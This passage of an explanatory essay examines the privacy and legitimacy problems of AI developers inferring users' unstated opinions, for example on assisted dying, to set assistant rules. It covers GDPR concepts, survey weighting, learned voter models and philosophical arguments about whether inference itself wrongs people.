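# Privacy harms of inferring people's unstated opinions to inform AI decisions

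## What it means to infer an opinion, and why AI developers might

Inferring an opinion means predicting what a person thinks from other information about them, without asking. Political campaigns do it when they guess which households will support a candidate, and survey statisticians do it when they estimate a respondent's answer to a skipped question. AI developers now have reason to do it too, because they want their systems to act according to human values, a goal known as alignment, but don't know what the public's values are on many political and moral questions. They can run surveys, and they can also estimate the views of the far larger number of people who never took one, using what those people have already typed into a chatbot. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether making such estimates wrongs the people concerned, and about what the law allows.

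### Stated, observed and inferred opinions

A stated opinion is one that a person gives on purpose, such as an answer to a pollster or a vote in a public consultation. An observed opinion shows in behaviour that somebody else records, such as a donation to a campaign or a signature on a petition. An inferred opinion is a political or moral view that somebody predicts a person holds, but that the person never stated for that purpose.

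European regulators use much the same division for data of every kind. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's joint body of data protection authorities, distinguished three kinds in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017): data that people provide, such as questionnaire answers; data that others observe about them, such as locations logged by an app; and data that others derive or infer, such as a credit score. The guidelines call inferred data "new" personal data. The word suits opinions because an inference, unlike a survey answer, may record a view the person never held.

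In ordinary text, there is no sharp line between observing an opinion and inferring one. Someone who tells a chatbot that the law on assisted dying is cruel has revealed an opinion, though not in answer to a survey. Someone who writes that their father begged for it to end has said nothing about the law, but most readers would guess at their view of it. Someone who only wants help with a parish newsletter has given a much weaker clue, useful only to a person who knows how other writers of parish newsletters tend to answer questions about assisted dying. *Data Is Power*, the campaign group Privacy International's report on profiling, warns that seemingly uninteresting data of this last kind can yield highly sensitive details, which may or may not be accurate.

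In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people react when a language model extracts their values from casual chats, imitates them and explains their values back to them. In one output they reproduce, the model went far beyond what the user had written. It concluded that the user had not voted because the user had sounded frustrated about something political and had complained of being bored at work on election day. That may have been true, but a person can be bored at work on election day and still vote.

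### The steps of an inference

Inferring an opinion starts with collecting data on people whose answers are known, including other information about them. Someone then fits a statistical model to identify which pieces of information tend to go with which answers, and uses it to predict the unknown answer of another person. The Article 29 Working Party describes profiling in the same three stages (collection, a search for correlations, application to an individual) and adds that the prediction often rests on "the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". Survey statisticians routinely use a long-standing version of this called imputation, in which they fill in a missing answer from the answers of similar respondents.

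The arithmetic can be quite simple. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, a review of methods for finding common ground among many people, describe a table known as the will matrix. Each row is a person, each column is a statement, and each cell holds that person's verdict on that statement. On a large consultation platform most cells are empty, because most people vote on only a handful of statements. Software can fill the gaps from the votes that people did cast. Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X rate one another's fact-checks, models the rating that user *u* would give note *n* as

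$v_{un} = m + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$

Here *m* is a baseline for everyone, $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates, and $i_n$ measures how helpful people of all kinds find the note. The last two numbers in the formula place the user and the note on a hidden scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave, then uses them to compute the ratings they did not give.

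Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *m* is 0.50, $i_u$ is 0.05, $i_n$ is 0.10 and $f_n$ is 0.5. The predicted rating is 0.95 for a user whose position $f_u$ is 0.6 and 0.35 for an otherwise identical user at −0.6, though neither has seen the note. A rating of a fact-check is not a moral view, but the same calculation works equally well for agreement with a moral statement.

Analysts don't have to decide in advance what the hidden scale measures. Revel and Pénigaud recount that in the late 1970s, Jean-François Steiner asked people to rate how much they liked each of 200 to 300 words. A standard technique for compressing tables of ratings produced an axis that analysts could read as duty versus pleasure. The word ratings carried information about people's outlook, even though no question had mentioned duty or pleasure.

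Chat logs are free text, which a language model can link to opinions. The model may not even need a survey to learn from, because its training text already contains many people's turns of phrase alongside their politics. The inference is still based on resemblance, so if a model gives a user a 70 per cent chance of favouring legal assisted dying, it has estimated how often people who write like that user favour it.

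### Why AI developers want opinion data

Developers of an assistant that talks to the public need some rule for how it handles contested subjects, and declining to take sides is one such rule. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had rewritten Claude's standing instructions so that it would avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terminology. Claude was also supposed to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing an opposing view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own. Developers also build such choices into training. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude, a document setting out the values and conduct the company wants from the model, at several stages of training.

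The choice of rule may matter a good deal to users. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot set up to persuade caused lasting shifts in participants' moral values. The finding does not show that an assistant with neutral instructions has the same effect, but it does give developers a reason to be cautious about writing the rules alone.

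OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of an exercise in gathering public input, says that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a method for training a language model on principles chosen by members of the public, cited evidence that the values in such models reflect a limited slice of society. It also said that researchers had no well-defined process for collecting the public's views and using them in training.

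The exercises so far have been small. *AI Risk Prioritization*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project, covers two weeks in June 2023 in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans submitted and ranked statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had committed to responding. OpenAI's own 2025 exercise drew on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its systems should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the written rules were a poorer guide to participants' wishes on politics than on, for instance, honesty. OpenAI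 acknowledged that the pool was small next to the world's population, that it included only people who could read English, and that on some questions no single default would satisfy everyone.

A properly random sample of 2,000 people will usually give the share who would say yes to a question to within about two percentage points, even for a very large population. Revel and Pénigaud call the assumption behind this the microcosm hypothesis. But real samples are rarely random, and they often include too few people to show what narrow groups think, such as older Catholics or young nurses. Each new question also needs a new survey, and users of a general assistant keep raising new contested questions.

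Chat logs are an appealing alternative because they already exist, cover a great many people and grow every day, but they do not cover everyone. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of political conversation in public collections of chats, treats its figures as descriptions of those collections only, because users had chosen the platform and the terms on which others could see their conversations. A developer with access to all its own logs has a fuller record of its customers, but those logs still leave out people who do not use its products.

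Revel and Pénigaud stress that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they decide, and that many people have no informed opinion ready. A prediction may therefore be a guess at an answer the person has not yet formed. The same problem affects surveys. Researchers have still built systems that predict how individuals would rate statements they have never seen.

### An example: a rule about assisted dying

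A developer might need to decide how its assistant discusses assisted dying, where a doctor helps a terminally ill patient end their life. The assistant could explain the legal options to anyone who raises the subject, or explain them only when asked directly and otherwise talk about palliative care. The developer has survey answers and chats from 2,000 users. It trains a model on both, then uses the model to predict the views of 1,000,000 other users from their chats, though none of them answered the survey. It averages these predictions and writes the rule that best matches the average.

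This procedure could cause harm at four points: predicting an opinion, storing the prediction, acting on it, and speaking for people the developer never asked.

When the developer makes the predictions, it assigns each of a million people a view on a serious moral question, and some of them will have kept that view from their families or their church. This is true even if no employee looks at an individual result and the software deletes each one within a second. If the developer keeps the predictions, the file linking account names to moral views can leak, and a court, a buyer or a later manager may find new uses for it. Acting on the predictions can mean treating users differently, for example by softening the assistant's answers for someone the model marks as an opponent. In the example, the developer acts only on the average, but the resulting rule still applies to every user, including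 those whose views the model got wrong.

Speaking for people is the least familiar of these harms, and it can occur even when the data are secure. The developer may announce that its rule reflects what its users think, though a million of them said nothing on the matter. Those users have no obvious way to find out what view the developer attributed to them, or to correct it. If the announcement refers to "the public", the developer is also speaking for people who have never used the assistant.

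Researchers who work on such predictions have anticipated some of these risks. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), which used posts from Debate.org and Reddit, warns in its ethics statement that inference could be misused by collecting personal data without informed consent or by scaling it "across millions of users". The concern is political advertising aimed at particular voters. The assisted-dying developer has a more public-spirited purpose but needs nearly the same methods.

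### The basic vocabulary of the GDPR

Much of the legal argument concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. *Article 4 Definitions*, a reproduction of the regulation's text, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name or an online identifier, such as a user account, is enough to identify someone. Processing means practically any operation on such data, including collection and storage. The controller, according to the plain-language summary in ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions*, decides why and how data are processed. In the example, the controller is the developer, and a company that only handles the data on the developer's behalf is a processor. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their preferences or behaviour.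 According to the Article 29 Working Party, a business that sorts its customers by age to get an overview is not profiling, because it draws no conclusion about any individual. The assisted-dying developer also wants only an overview, but it produces one by drawing conclusions about a million individuals. Special category data, which Article 9 protects most strictly, include data revealing political opinions and philosophical beliefs. Lawyers dispute how far that protection extends to guesses.

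The GDPR also applies to developers outside the EU when they process data to offer goods or services to people in the EU or to monitor behaviour that takes place there. This rule is in Article 3, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces in *CHAPTER I* on its website.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing what counts as personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. Talks on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its position.

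### Four positions

Defenders of prediction hold that estimating the views of people who were not asked can give them some weight in decisions that would otherwise rest on the few who answered. Some critics object to the inference itself. They hold that a person is entitled to keep a view private, and that working it out without permission wrongs them even if nobody uses the result. Many researchers who study privacy mathematically disagree, holding that learning a general pattern from statistics violates nobody's privacy, even when the pattern allows a good guess about a particular person. Other writers think that focusing on the individual misses much of the harm, which falls on groups and on people whose data were never in the system.

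## The case for predicting the views of people who were not asked

Defenders of prediction start by pointing out that few people answer when asked for their views. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that studies a public question and makes recommendations. According to Revel and Pénigaud, about 8 to 13 per cent of people invited to one agree to join, so an organiser would have to invite roughly 770 to 1,250 people to fill 100 seats. The organiser can choose among the volunteers to balance ages and incomes, but all of them will still be people willing to spend several weekends discussing policy.

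A developer that counts only the answers it receives in effect assumes that everyone else agrees with the people who replied. Defenders of prediction regard that as a guess too, and a worse one than a model could make. They also argue that people should not lose influence by not replying. A nurse who works nights and ignores every survey invitation will live with the assistant's rule on assisted dying just as much as a retired teacher who fills in every questionnaire. Statisticians already impute the answers that respondents skip, and defenders propose doing the same for people who skipped the whole survey.

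Proponents also point to the number of decisions. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) note that ordinary voting requires people to find the time to vote, and ideally to inform themselves, whenever a new dilemma arises. They would prefer to consult the voters on each decision, but where decisions have to be automatic, they propose using learned models of the voters instead, an approach they call virtual democracy. An AI assistant that handles contested questions all day is an obvious candidate for this approach.

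The comparison with imputation is weaker than it looks. When someone who agreed to take a survey skips a question, the statistician fills the gap from that person's other answers. Someone who never opened the survey has neither agreed to take part nor given any answers, so the developer must get information from somewhere else, such as the person's chats.

### Correcting a survey by groups

Multilevel regression with poststratification is a standard way for survey statisticians to correct for missing people without guessing what any one of them thinks. The regression estimates how opinion varies with characteristics such as age and religion. Poststratification then weights the estimate for each kind of person by how many such people are in the population, usually according to a census.

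Suppose 2,000 people say whether an assistant should explain the legal options for assisted dying to anyone who raises the subject.

| Group | Share of the public | Respondents | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, not Catholic | 40% | 1,200 | 80% |
| 50 or over, not Catholic | 35% | 600 | 70% |
| Under 50, Catholic | 10% | 180 | 60% |
| 50 or over, Catholic | 15% | 20 | 30% |

Of all respondents, 74.7 per cent said yes. But older Catholics make up 15 per cent of the public and only 1 per cent of the sample. Weighting each group's answer by its share of the public lowers the figure to 67 per cent.

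That still leaves 20 people speaking for 15 per cent of the country, and with so few answers the 30 per cent could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The regression deals with this by borrowing from the other groups. Among non-Catholics, the older group is 10 points less favourable than the younger one. Among people under 50, Catholics are 20 points less favourable than non-Catholics. If both differences carry over, older Catholics should be at about 50 per cent. The method then settles on a compromise between what the 20 people said and what the general pattern suggests:

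$\hat{p} = \dfrac{n\bar{y} + k\mu}{n + k}$

Here *n* is the number of answers in the group, $\bar{y}$ is the share who said yes, $\mu$ is the share that the general pattern suggests, and *k* is the number of answers that the pattern counts as. A real model estimates *k* from the data. If *k* is 20, the estimate for older Catholics is (20 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.50) / 40, or 40 per cent. The other groups have enough answers that the same adjustment would barely change their estimates, so leaving those as they are gives a final figure of 68.5 per cent.

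The calculation needs the survey and a set of census totals, and it addresses much of the problem that defenders of prediction describe. It does not attribute an opinion to any particular person who did not answer.

The method cannot fully correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't, because it assumes that the two think alike within each group. Older Catholics who answer questions about chatbots may well be less devout than those who ignore such questions. If nine in ten older Catholics never answer, and only 20 per cent of those would say yes, the final figure is nearly three points too high, and nothing in the survey would reveal the error.

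Predicting individual views from people's chats might help here. Chats could show that the silent older Catholics write about Mass and parish life far more than the ones who answered, and a model could lower its estimate to reflect that. But the model would have learned what parish life implies about assisted dying from people who did answer, so this method also needs an assumption, that people who write alike think alike whether or not they answer surveys. I see no way to check this without getting answers from some of the people who did not respond at first, perhaps by paying a random few hundred of them. That follow-up would also show directly how the silent differ from the rest, without a prediction for each of them.

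### Learned models of individual voters

The best-known attempt to let software vote on people's behalf used data from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them whom it should spare, 13 times per session. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 visitors, to build a system that could choose an outcome in dilemmas that no visitor had seen.

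They described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many people of each kind would die and whether they were crossing legally. For each visitor *i*, they then looked for the list of weights, $\beta_i$, that best explained that visitor's choices. The modelled probability that the visitor prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

$\Phi(\beta_i^\top (x - z))$

where $\Phi$ turns a difference in score into a probability using the normal distribution. If a visitor's weight for each extra life spared is 0.5, and *x* spares two more people than *z* but is otherwise identical, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 84 per cent. Finally, the researchers averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. When a dilemma arises, the system picks the outcome with the highest score under the average.

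The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes to choose from and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure agreement between models. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test agreement with the visitors themselves, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma. They concede that 14 choices per visitor, the average in their data, may be too few for an accurate model. In simulations with invented voters, whose true preferences they knew, the method picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100.

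Visitors to Moral Machine knew that they were giving moral judgements about self-driving cars. But the site's original purpose was to study how people make such judgements, and Noothigattu and colleagues write that they began their own work when they realised that the same data could be used to automate decisions. Visitors could therefore agree to the study without agreeing to have a model vote for them.

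Averaging also disadvantages minorities. If 70 voters give some consideration a weight of +1 and 30 give it −1, the average is +0.4, and the 70 get their way whenever that consideration matters. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites evidence of this effect and proposes consulting every person's model at each decision, then combining the results with voting rules meant to give smaller groups their share of influence over time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) instead looks for a better kind of average, and suggests using it to combine the scoring models that developers train on different users' preferences. The choice affects privacy as well as fairness, because a developer that averages can delete the individual models afterwards, while one that consults them at each decision has to keep a model of every user's morals.

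### Stand-ins that people built for themselves

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with people who knew what their models were for. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the destinations by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Over a year, the researchers helped donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. They paid participants $10 an hour, and 15 of the 23 they recruited finished.

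Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and software fitted a model to their answers. They could also write their own scoring rule. The researchers then showed them both models and the cases where the two disagreed, and asked which represented them better. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the fitted models matched people's answers between 56 and 94 per cent of the time.

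One man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over a fitted model, even though his rule matched only 76 per cent of his answers and the model matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A developer predicting his views without consulting him would have picked the more accurate model and overruled him.

For each donation, the system used each participant's chosen model to rank the possible recipients, then combined the rankings with the Borda count, which gives the last option no points, the next one up one point, and so on. The participants decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the non-profit's staff 46 per cent of the total weight. A staff member saw the top twelve recommendations and made the final choice. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had,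 with no loss of efficiency.

Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, studied what happens to such a vote when the predictions are wrong. They proved that the Borda count will very probably rank two options in the right order if the true gap between them is large enough, and that the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. A broad family of rules based on head-to-head majorities lacks this guarantee. The result supports virtual democracy, but the proof assumes that each voter's error is independent random noise around that voter's true ranking. If a model underestimates religious users' opposition to assisted dying, it makes the same mistake about all of them, and adding voters does not cancel it.

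### Language models as representatives

The food and car systems could only compare options that someone had already described with a fixed list of features. Language models can estimate how a person would react to a newly written statement, and researchers have used these estimates to look for positions that a group could accept.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method for summarizing a group's views in a few statements. In the version that Revel and Pénigaud recount, 100 people answered a survey and rated some example statements. A language model then wrote new statements and predicted how each person would rate them. To represent 100 people with five statements, the method looks for a statement that 20 of them would like, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the search among the rest. The individual predictions provided a mathematical guarantee of representation, but participants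 later liked the results about as much as statements that a language model had written without predicting anyone's ratings.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, worked with groups of about five people. Each participant ranked some statements on an unrelated issue, and the researchers trained a separate model on each person's rankings to predict which draft compromise that person would prefer. Participants then ranked the top four drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, so the predictions were used only to choose the shortlist. The United Nations uses a platform called Remesh in peacebuilding. Remesh predicts the votes that participants did not cast, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent, and its process also ends with a vote by the participants.

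Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, went further in letting people see what a model had concluded about them. An AI interviewed recruited participants for 45 minutes about their lives and about three workplace policies, such as raising the minimum wage. A language model read each transcript and estimated the person's support for a proposal from 0 to 100. Participants could then see themselves among the others on a chart, listen to clips explaining why people held their views, and press a button to dispute their placement.

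In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the chart trusted the process more and thought it more legitimate, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. They did not become consistently more curious about other people or more willing to talk to them. The result supports showing people one another's reasons more than it supports replacing votes with predictions, since the participants also voted on every proposal.

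The people whose views these systems predicted had all rated statements, answered dilemmas or sat through an interview, and the software used their responses to predict their views on new questions. The developer in the assisted-dying example, by contrast, wants to predict the views of a million people who gave no answers. Revel and Pénigaud mention one proposal without participants, in which researchers would simulate a citizens' assembly and align a powerful AI system with its conclusions, but the simulated citizens need not correspond to any real person.

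### What developers have learned by asking

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, took the opposite approach and asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they sought a sample that roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on existing rules or added their own, so they could raise concerns the organisers had not thought of. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting principles, and it showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions while performing tasks equally well. Less bias is an improvement, but it does not show that the model handles contested questions the way the participants would want.

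OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before its larger exercise in 2025. It compared the views of the 2025 participants with its Model Spec, the written standard for its models' behaviour, and in response changed some of the rules they disagreed with. It did this without predicting the views of anyone who had not taken part.

A random sample of 1,000 would be large enough for most yes-or-no questions. The harder problems are who agrees to answer and how carefully they think about their answers. Citizens' assemblies produce more considered answers. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, cite the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion as prominent examples. But Fulay and colleagues point out that an assembly of 100 to 200 members can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Assemblies also depend on their organisers, who choose the experts and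 usually frame the question.

Defenders of prediction can fairly argue that asking a sample also means attributing views to people who never gave them. The organisers of a citizens' assembly, for example, claim that its 150 members show what millions would conclude if they had the same time and information, and none of those millions can check this. But the organisers attribute that conclusion to the public as a whole, without creating a record of what any absent person supposedly believes.

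### Asking a sample for permission

Kyi and colleagues would use the same kind of body to decide whether a company may use people's data at all. They propose consent assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear from the parties involved, discuss a planned use of data, and decide on behalf of everyone affected whether to allow it and on what conditions. One of their two scenarios is training generative AI. They argue that individual consent has failed in practice because people click through notices without reading them, and that it cannot work for data that companies collected years ago for another purpose.

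They reject the alternative of predicting whether each person would consent. Such predictions need a great deal of personal data, users cannot see what a company's model has inferred about them, and a system that decides for people may leave them with less control than before. Mostly the same objections could apply to predicting people's opinions on assisted dying. A consent assembly could decide whether a developer may make those predictions, but nobody has tried one yet.

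Predicting the views of people who were not asked also raises a worry about those who would have refused. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) address this with mathematical rules for deciding which options a society should consent to, given what each member finds acceptable. An option should have enough support, should not place a disproportionate burden on a minority, and should not pass if a clearly better one is available.

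Minorities are protected because a group of *s* people out of *n* can block an option if every one of them finds it unacceptable and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. Suppose an assembly is considering ten policies on inferring users' opinions, ranging from a complete ban to selling the results, and 30 per cent of its members find every policy except the ban unacceptable. If these members agree on their ranking, they can block a policy when they prefer more than seven of the ten to it, so they can rule out the two they like least. Under simple majority rule, the other 70 per cent could approve any of the ten.

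In tests on five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas, rules that lacked these protections did violate them. But the method requires knowing what each member finds acceptable. If a developer predicted that too, the same question of permission would arise about the new prediction. Whatever an assembly decides, the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous was written with individuals in mind.

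### What prediction could add

Defenders of individual-level prediction need to show both that surveys miss people and that prediction recovers information that better ways of asking people and better statistics would not.

Predicting answers to new questions is the easier part of their case to make. Rather than run a survey for each question, a developer could ask a panel of volunteers to build models of themselves, as Lee and colleagues did, and consult those models between surveys. Testing would be needed to show how faithfully the models represented the volunteers' views, but the volunteers would have authorised the models and could inspect them and withdraw.

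Authorised stand-ins do little to reduce non-response, however. Someone who will not spend ten minutes on a survey is unlikely to spend several hours training a stand-in. Lee and colleagues lost 8 of their 23 participants, and all but one of the original group were white. Perhaps a quicker process, built into an assistant that people already use, would attract more people who ignore surveys, but the stand-ins would still represent the kind of person who agrees to have one.

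The food project also shows how asking people for their views can miss those with the most at stake. Lee and colleagues did not include the clients who ate the donated food, because the non-profit had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and the researchers judged that the clients knew too little about how donations were allocated. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, so people rather than a model guessed the clients' views. It is hard to object to this as strongly as to a secret profile of each client, because the staff knew the clients, the guess concerned them as a group, and everyone could see who was speaking for them. Lee and colleagues said they would look for ways to include the clients directly.

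People leave surveys unanswered for different reasons. A nurse who works night shifts may never have seen the invitation, while another user may have read it and decided that her view on assisted dying was none of the developer's business. Predicting both of their opinions gives the nurse some influence, which she might welcome, but it also infers a view that the other user chose to withhold. A developer could partly separate the two cases by letting people opt out of prediction, although people who never see the survey may never see that offer either.

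The case for prediction is therefore strongest when people are hard to reach, demographic corrections are likely to fail, and the developer can check its guesses against real answers from people who did not respond at first. The case for using prediction as a general substitute for asking is much weaker. On most questions, a developer could learn much of what it needs from a decent survey, poststratification and a paid follow-up, without inferring an opinion for each of a million accounts.

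### Opinions that people have not formed yet

The nurse may not have an opinion about how an assistant should discuss assisted dying, although the discussion so far has assumed she does. People often work out what they want only when they have to decide. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the same person may vote one way in secret and another way in public, and neither vote is obviously the real one. They write that most AI tools for collective decisions infer preferences and are not designed to change them. Yet one of the main purposes of democratic discussion is to give people reasons to change their minds.

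In a study by Lee and colleagues, one volunteer at first favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others. When she had to write down a rule, she decided that size should not matter. A model trained on her first answers would have predicted, perhaps quite accurately, a preference she was about to abandon.

Even perfect predictions of each person's views may not settle what a group wants, because the result can depend on the voting rule. Revel and Pénigaud give the example of seven voters and three options. Four voters rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a wins if only first choices count, with four votes out of seven. Under the Borda count, b wins by nine points to eight. A developer that knew all seven rankings would still have to choose a voting rule, and the voters' opinions would not determine which one to use.

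Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the output of such tools should guide public discussion but never bind anyone. People cannot see how a language model turned a million chats into a decision, as they can with a show of hands. A model also cannot be held accountable for its decision as an official can, and citizens who deferred to it because its account of their wishes seemed more accurate than their own would give up the habit of governing themselves.

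Defenders of prediction can fairly answer some of these objections. Surveys also record half-formed opinions, and they are still useful. More importantly, the developer will write some rule about assisted dying whether or not the public deliberates first. If the realistic alternative is a few employees' idea of what users want, a rough estimate of what users actually think may well be better. Revel and Pénigaud themselves accept that imperfect pictures of public opinion help a society understand itself.

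A bolder reply is that a developer could predict what people *would* think after careful discussion, much as deliberative polls try to show what an informed public would conclude. But deliberative polls have real people discuss the question. The developer would be attributing to the nurse a view she does not hold, based on a discussion she never had, and she would find the prediction even harder to correct.

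How much the objection matters depends on how the developer uses its estimate. If the developer publishes the estimate, invites users to dispute it, and treats it as one reason among several for choosing a rule, the prediction works much like a poll. If it bases the rule directly on the average and tells users that they chose it, the rule binds people to an opinion that many of them had not yet formed.

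## The case that the inference itself wrongs the person

A developer might estimate opinion on assisted dying and treat the result as no more than a poll. Some philosophers would say it has still wronged some of its users, because it has worked out convictions they had chosen to keep to themselves. On this view, a good purpose might justify the inference, but deleting the prediction afterwards would not undo it.

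A useful test of the claim leaves out leaks, lost jobs and manipulation, which nearly everyone agrees are bad. Suppose a woman opposes assisted dying and has told nobody. A model correctly guesses her view from her chats, nobody treats her any differently, and she never finds out.

### Control over self-disclosure

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. Twitter users who signed up received an alert when someone they followed posted a tweet that suggested distress. The app scanned people's tweets without telling them or asking for their consent. Samaritans said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It withdrew the app nine days after the launch, following a public outcry.

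The charity's reasoning has a philosophical pedigree. In 1975 Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people who leave a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it have waived their right to keep it private, even if they left it there by accident. The same logic seems to cover whatever a viewer can deduce from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reject it with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

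1. People have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others.
2. They can waive that right over a piece of information only by intending to.
3. Someone who makes one fact public often does not intend to publish what others can deduce from it.
4. The right therefore still covers the deduced fact, and anyone who sets out to deduce it, with reason to think the person wanted it private, infringes the right.

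Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage people to donate theirs for research. She does not realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder. A researcher, Brian, discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers. Most readers will agree that Brian wrongs her. Rumbold and Wilson then imagine that Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and that he deduces her condition from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy merely by making the effort to deduce it, even if he tells nobody. Showing that the woman with the secret view on assisted dying is wronged requires this stronger claim, since nobody publishes anything about her.

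Rumbold and Wilson soften the claim in several ways. Other moral considerations can outweigh the right, so a detective may investigate a suspect. The duty does not apply when an observer cannot help noticing something, and it covers only what the observer has reason to think the person would want to keep private. They would allow researchers to use people's tweets to detect flu but not suicidal thoughts, because flu carries no stigma.

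Views on assisted dying fall somewhere between the two. Many people will tell anyone who asks, others tell nobody, and the developer does not know which users are which. Rumbold and Wilson say that the majority's habits cannot settle how much privacy it is reasonable to expect, because a fact that most people share freely may be intensely private within a minority. That favours caution about inferring a devout user's doubts. They also leave open whether the right to privacy applies when analysts combine many people's data without trying to identify anyone.

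The second premise is the most open to attack. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, points out that on some accounts consent is an act of communication, so a person whose conduct communicates consent has given it, whatever they privately intended. Mainz adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what users share online. Whether they know enough for their silence to count as consent is partly an empirical question, which user surveys can help answer.

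### Inference as a way of looking

In *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the morality of privacy, Munch (2021) defends a similar conclusion without relying on what people intended to waive. If a neighbour X-rays someone's safe and reads the letter inside, most people would call that a violation of privacy even though the neighbour takes nothing. Suppose the neighbour instead uses a statistical model that predicts the letter's contents just as reliably. The owner locked the letter away to stop people learning what it said, and the neighbour has learned it either way. Unless the two methods differ in some morally important way, the prediction violates the owner's privacy too.

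The evidence does differ, because the X-ray image depends on what the letter says, while a prediction from similar people's answers would stay the same if the woman quietly changed her mind about assisted dying. It is hard to see why this should matter much to her if the prediction is correct and very reliable. But the argument works only for predictions about as reliable as an X-ray, and a guess based on a parish newsletter is far less reliable.

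### Duties about what to believe

In *Doxastic Wronging*, Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about. In one of their examples, a man with a drinking problem has been sober for eight months. He comes home from a reception where a colleague spilled wine on his sleeve, and his partner smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. He seems to have a complaint against her even if she never acts on the belief. They argue that people care what others think of them for its own sake, and can reasonably feel wronged by the belief itself as well as by its effects. If so, a belief about someone's politics might wrong them too.

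A rival explanation of the example is that the partner wrongs him by not asking before she draws her conclusion, and her belief is only the result of that failure. The same complaint may apply to a developer that predicts a million opinions when it could have asked for them.

Munch more cautiously argues that privacy rights could bear directly on what people ought to believe if some controversial claims about knowledge and belief are true. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, compares privacy violations to direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse for an illicit reason such as race. On this account, people violate someone's privacy when they believe or know something about that person for an illicit reason. Some inferences would therefore violate privacy and others would not, depending on, for example, whether a person's religion is an acceptable reason for attributing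 a view on assisted dying to them.

All these arguments apply better to partners and neighbours than to a developer. Software that assigns the woman a score and then deletes it does not obviously believe anything about her, and the company's employees see only an average. Anyone applying the arguments here has to claim either that the company believes what its software computes or that running the software itself wrongs her.

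### Contextual integrity

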